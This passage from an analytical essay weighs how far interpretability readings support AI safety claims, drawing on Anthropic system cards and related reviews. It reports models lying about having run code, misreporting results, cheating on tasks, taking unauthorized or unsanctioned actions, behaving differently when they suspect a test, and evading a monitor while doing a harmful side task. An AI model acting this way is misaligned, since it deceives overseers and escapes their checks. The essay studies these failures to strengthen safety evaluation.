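The last three rows adapt the approach of Richards, who fixed four possible verdicts in advance. Here are three results the researcher might get, assuming the null model scores far lower in each.

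| Active on cancelled events | Active on other sentences | Difference (95 percent interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 69 points (59 to 79) | Supported |
| 70 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 55 points (44 to 66) | Inconclusive |
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20 points (6 to 34) | Failed |

Another researcher might reasonably choose 40 points instead of 50, but choosing 40 after seeing the second result would have turned an inconclusive test into a success. Researchers also need to set the activation cutoff in advance, because a cutoff of 2 would count sentences like the one about the closed museum as active.

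A claim that the model uses the feature would need its own registered prediction, such as how suppressing the feature would change the probability of "because".

After the third result, the researcher should read the 40 sentences that were not supposed to activate the feature. The researcher might find a better label this way, but would then need to test it on a new set of sentences.

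## What a safety claim requires of interpretability evidence

A researcher who mislabels the ferry feature can correct the label and test it again, but a company that misreads a model before releasing it may discover the mistake only once people are using the model. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the testing reports it publishes with its models, cite interpretations of the models' internals as evidence about the models' honesty and awareness of being tested.

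### Who makes the readings and who checks them

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a procedure that begins with transcripts the company's behavioral monitoring had flagged as concerning. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the kind of tool Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, turns the model's activation at a token into a short English description. An investigator built on Claude reads each transcript and uses these descriptions to look for places where the model's internal state differs from what it wrote. Claude sorts the findings into groups, and people review them.

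In one coding session, the model had no way to run code but told the user that in its runs the second version "wins decisively". We can tell that this claim was false without an NLA. But the NLA's descriptions at those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which gives us a reason to think that the model represented the claim as false while making it. That would make the claim a lie rather than a mistake, which is much harder to check, because the activations might carry the fact that no run had taken place even if this fact played no part in what the model wrote.

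Another case came from a simulated months-long conversation between the model and a dependent user. Nobody mentioned grading, but the NLA described part of the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example". This reading has some outside support, since the model also considered in its visible reasoning whether the conversation was a test, though only briefly and much later.

Anthropic lists ten patterns of this kind and concludes that none indicates a significant misalignment concern. In one, the model took an unauthorized action after apparently deciding that the environment was fake. The conclusion may be right, but it is hard for readers to judge because Anthropic gives no error rate for these readings and does not say how many transcripts the investigator covered. All the activations also came from an early version of the model. The investigator is itself a Claude model, which may bias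 how it interprets Claude. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 graded bad transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had written them. That bias is small, and Anthropic could test the investigator for it in the same way.

Other cards make broader claims. In June, Anthropic reported that its analyses indicated Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were "transgressive" as it took them. For Claude Sonnet 5, it reported that the model's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

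In the November card for Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioral audit scored at least 6 out of 10 for this awareness, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). A judge gives a 6 or more if the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice that the model makes. *Section 4a*, a summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of audit transcripts. We can't compare this figure with the 43 percent, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on it.

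cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behavior, in size or even in direction. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test makes an audit look too reassuring. A model that misbehaves because it thinks the setting is fake makes the audit look too alarming.

Outside reviewers have mostly not tested whether an NLA's description of an activation is true, and none of the three reviews described here does so. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, using benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic staff member and ten business days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR (2026) later assessed Mythos 5.2 on similar terms. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*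 compares the card's transparency and verifiability with those of other cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but does not evaluate the models directly.

### Claiming to have found deception

*White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods, lists labels given to SAE features in Mythos Preview, including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Suppose a team inspects 10,000 features, one of which is truly of concern, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that a flagged feature is really of concern is

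$$P(\text{concern} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of features that are of concern, $s$ is the share of those that the team flags, and $f$ is the share of harmless features that it flags by mistake. Even if the team never misses a real case, the answer here is 1 in 101, or about 1 percent.

A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. In the table below, each test catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and a feature stays on the list only if every test flags it.

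| Tests | False alarms left | Chance that a flagged feature is of concern | Chance of missing the real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 45% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 99% | 27% |

Each added test makes an accusation more credible and a miss more likely, so the same procedure can't be ideal for both supporting accusations and avoiding misses. False alarms fall this fast only if the tests use different evidence, so three people reading the same top-activating examples would not count as three tests. An intervention is a better second test because it produces new evidence.

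Investigators can also reduce false alarms by starting with suspicious transcripts, as Anthropic did in September. If 1 in 20 flagged transcripts contains a real case, a positive result from a single test with the same error rates has an 83 percent chance of being real. But if a model hides its misbehavior well enough to avoid the behavioral monitor, its transcripts will never reach the investigator.

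Finding a feature that really concerns suspicion does not establish deception. A feature labeled "avoiding suspicion" might be active because the model is reading a spy novel, looking for fraud in a company's accounts, or hiding something from its user. Only the last is deception by the model, but the label is the same in all three cases.

### Claiming to have found none

A clean search is informative only if the method would probably have found a problem had there been one. Researchers can estimate this with planted mechanisms. If a method has a true miss rate of $m$, the chance that it finds all of $n$ independent planted cases is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

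$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Planted cases, all found | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A method that gets a perfect score on 30 planted cases could therefore still miss nearly one in ten. If it misses one of the 30, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about 15 percent. These limits assume that the planted cases resemble the problem people are worried about, so 30 models made with a single training recipe would not be enough.

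A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when the method misses fewer problems. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden problem, and the method never raises false alarms. After a clean result, that chance falls to about 1 percent if the method misses one problem in ten, but only to about 5 percent if it misses half. Missing half is realistic, since the auditing agent in *AuditBench* failed about that often with interpretability tools even on the easiest group of models.

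The September card includes a search for sandbagging, but it used transcripts, not internal readings. Anthropic sampled 500 transcripts from tests on chemical and biological weapons and 300 from cybersecurity tests, and a grader model rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader never misses a case, sandbagging could still occur in up to 0.6 percent of the first set and 1 percent of the second. Those limits are low enough for most purposes, since a model would have to sandbag often to change its overall score by much. The weak point is the grader, because more transcripts won't help if it can't recognize careful sandbagging. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its visible reasoning.

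Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows where such results enter a larger argument. It claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims. The current alignment assessment and experience with earlier models each make such misalignment "unlikely". The models' actual training and experience with deliberately adversarial training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

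Four moderately reassuring findings can together be very reassuring if they could not all be wrong for the same reason, but the first two probably could be. If Anthropic's tests miss a certain kind of misalignment now, similar tests may have missed it in earlier models, in which case those models' good record is partly due to the tests' failure to detect it. The risk report lists one such possibility among its limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

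One of these judgments has already changed. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties and described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. By September, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low. It attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, not to a reading of their internals. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations.

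### Four proposed standards

Researchers have proposed several standards for interpretability evidence, mainly for use in papers. With small changes, most would also apply to a system card.

The simplest requirement is the reporting checklist in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, which found large swings in automated scores. The checklist covers the text used, how many examples were chosen and how, the number of random draws, the model that wrote the explanations, and at least one measure of stability. The paper also proposes a pass mark. When researchers repeat the test on new draws, the intraclass correlation (ICC) should be at least 0.5, and the top features on two draws should overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. None of the four scores in the paper's own experiments would pass, since the highest ICC across draws was 0.35. The paper treats a pass as a minimum condition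 for comparing scores, not as proof that they measure interpretability.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* recommends that researchers report each automated score alongside the best score a simple rule achieves on the same items without the explanation. They should also report how much of a simulation score comes from picking out the right tokens within a passage.

Anthropic could test its investigator by adapting the comparison with a simple rule and Chen's test with shuffled explanations. One copy would read only the transcript, a second would also get the NLA's descriptions, and a third would get the transcript with descriptions from a different transcript. If the first copy correctly identified as many fabrications as the second, the descriptions would have added nothing to the search. That might well happen in the coding session, where the transcript alone shows that the model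 had no way to run code. If the third copy did as well as the second, the investigator would not be relying on the descriptions' content.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, are concerned with causal claims, such as the claim that a model behaves well because it has noticed a test. They want authors to follow five rules:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to establish the cause.
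3. List the assumptions it needs in a numbered section.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show what happens if it is wrong, or say what evidence would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

In April, Anthropic reported in the Mythos Preview system card that it had measured the model's unspoken awareness of being evaluated and then inhibited its internal representations of that awareness. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the purpose was to see whether behavior changed. If a model behaved just as well afterwards, this would suggest that its good behavior did not depend on thinking it was in a test, provided the intervention had removed the awareness. Lin and Liu warn that a null result can also mean that the information is spread more widely than the researchers assumed. Researchers could check whether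 the awareness remained by training a new probe on the altered activations. If the probe could still tell tests from real use, the awareness had probably survived.

The evidence that papers neglect these assumptions is weaker than the argument for stating them. Lin and Liu first audited ten papers they had chosen themselves, and one person did all the coding. None of the papers had a section on its assumptions. Five treated a test score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part.

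For the second audit, two people coded 30 papers. They again found no section on assumptions, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would seldom reveal one. Their kappa on whether papers disclosed assumptions was 0.26. The number of papers that used a test score in place of a causal argument was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu suggest the coders disagreed because papers do not state their assumptions clearly, but a vague rubric or missing text could also explain the disagreement. They say their position does not depend on how common the problem is, which is fair, since a causal claim needs its assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs.

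Lin and Liu also answer several objections. Researchers who see their work as engineering can avoid the rules by not making causal claims. The rules do not commit anyone to a particular theory of causation, so the field can adopt them before it matures. The most serious worry is that authors will paste in a standard paragraph. Lin and Liu can only ask reviewers to look for assumptions that matter and evidence that could count against those assumptions.

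Hu and colleagues offer principles for reasoning from an observation to a mechanism. They first warn that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. They then advise researchers to treat their choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis, show that the model uses the information they found, and work out what a component does as well as whether it matters. The last two principles are to establish how components depend on one another and to find what stays the same across models and conditions.

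Finding that a component matters is not enough to support a safety claim, as an example from neuroscience shows. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change disrupts other circuits, so the silencing experiment alone would make the region seem more important than it is. Similarly, if suppressing an "avoiding suspicion" feature makes a model stop lying, the feature may have caused the lies, or the suppression may have disturbed something else.

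The final principle is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a single "deception feature". Hu and colleagues cite work in which individual features varied between separately trained SAEs, although the SAEs occupied similar regions of the activation space. A claim about the region might therefore hold after retraining when a claim about the feature would not. The principles include no numerical thresholds, so two teams could follow them and still disagree about whether the evidence is enough.

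These proposals would catch different errors.

| Error | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| The best ten features change with the random draw | The stability measure in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* |
| A program scores well by counting marks | Chen's comparison with simple rules |
| A patch works through a route the model does not normally use | Lin and Liu's rules, if the authors test the assumption that rules this out |
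| The model represents a fact but does not use it | Hu and colleagues' principle about information in use |
| A "coffee" feature also responds to "coffin" | Near-miss examples, which none of the four requires |
| The method misses a hidden objective | Planted cases, which none of the four requires |

The last row matters most when a team claims to have found nothing. Even if the team reported its text and random draws, beat every simple rule and listed its assumptions, readers would still not know how often its method misses a hidden objective.

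### How much evidence each use needs

The amount of evidence should depend on what people will do with it and on the cost of being wrong.

| Use | Evidence that would be reasonable |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to investigate | A single reading, even if most such readings are wrong |
| Saying what a feature responds to | Correct predictions on new text, near misses included, that hold up on fresh draws |
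| Saying why a model did something | An intervention whose result rival explanations do not predict, with its assumptions stated |
| Delaying a release | A worrying reading that a different kind of test supports |
| Supporting a release | A measured miss rate on varied planted cases, a threshold set in advance, and a check by outsiders with access to the activations |

A 1 percent chance of being right is good enough for deciding which features to investigate. At an hour per feature, one person could check all 101 flagged features and find the real case in about two and a half weeks, which is worth the time if the case is serious. But a 1 percent chance is far too low to justify telling the public that a model is deceptive.

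The last two rows require different amounts of evidence because one error is more harmful than the other. A false alarm may delay a release by a few weeks, while false reassurance may put a dangerous model into use. Requiring proof of deception before delaying a release would favor the riskier choice whenever the evidence is unclear. But a company that stopped for every unsupported reading would soon learn to ignore them, so some second test is still necessary.

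Setting thresholds in advance would address a complaint in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which describes Anthropic's marginal risk judgments as "a function of vibes". According to Mowshowitz, the company gathers a lot of data, sees the numbers go up, and then decides whether the new model has crossed a line. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low. But without preregistered thresholds, outsiders can't tell in advance what result would change the decision.

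### Using readings together with behavioral tests

Imperfect internal readings can still be useful if they miss different problems than other tests do. Suppose behavioral tests catch 60 percent of hidden problems and internal readings catch 50 percent. If a team applies both to every transcript and the two methods' misses are independent, together they catch 80 percent. If the readings catch only problems that the behavioral tests also catch, the total stays at 60 percent.

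If the team instead applies the readings only to transcripts that behavioral monitoring has flagged, the total can't exceed 60 percent, however good the readings are. The September card used this arrangement, so the readings could help explain a known problem but not uncover a new one. For Mythos 5.2, according to cheema, the investigator reviewed every transcript it scored from the behavioral audit, so the readings could reveal problems that the behavioral tests missed.

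Behavioral tests can also supply what the readings lack. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test that gave models a task on which they could cheat, with or without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. This is the kind of effect size that cheema asked Anthropic for. The result comes from one change to one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

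The same project shows how a reading could help even if it isn't proof. While skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating, peralice found Fable 5.2's account of its work so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. On a closer look, the model had misreported numbers in its own code. An NLA description like "never actually ran it" at the right token could have shown the reviewer where to look, and checking the code would then have settled whether the grader was right.

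Researchers could use existing material to test whether readings catch what behavioral monitors miss. In one benchmark, Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. The model succeeded 16 to 17 percent of the time when the monitor had access to its reasoning and about 25 percent when it did not. The researchers know which runs the monitor missed, so they could give an investigator the NLA's descriptions of those runs, mixed with descriptions of harmless runs, and count how many the investigator classifies correctly. The result would probably overstate how well the readings work, because the harmful task is in the model's instructions and therefore in its activations, whereas a model acting on its own would have no such instructions for the readings to pick up.
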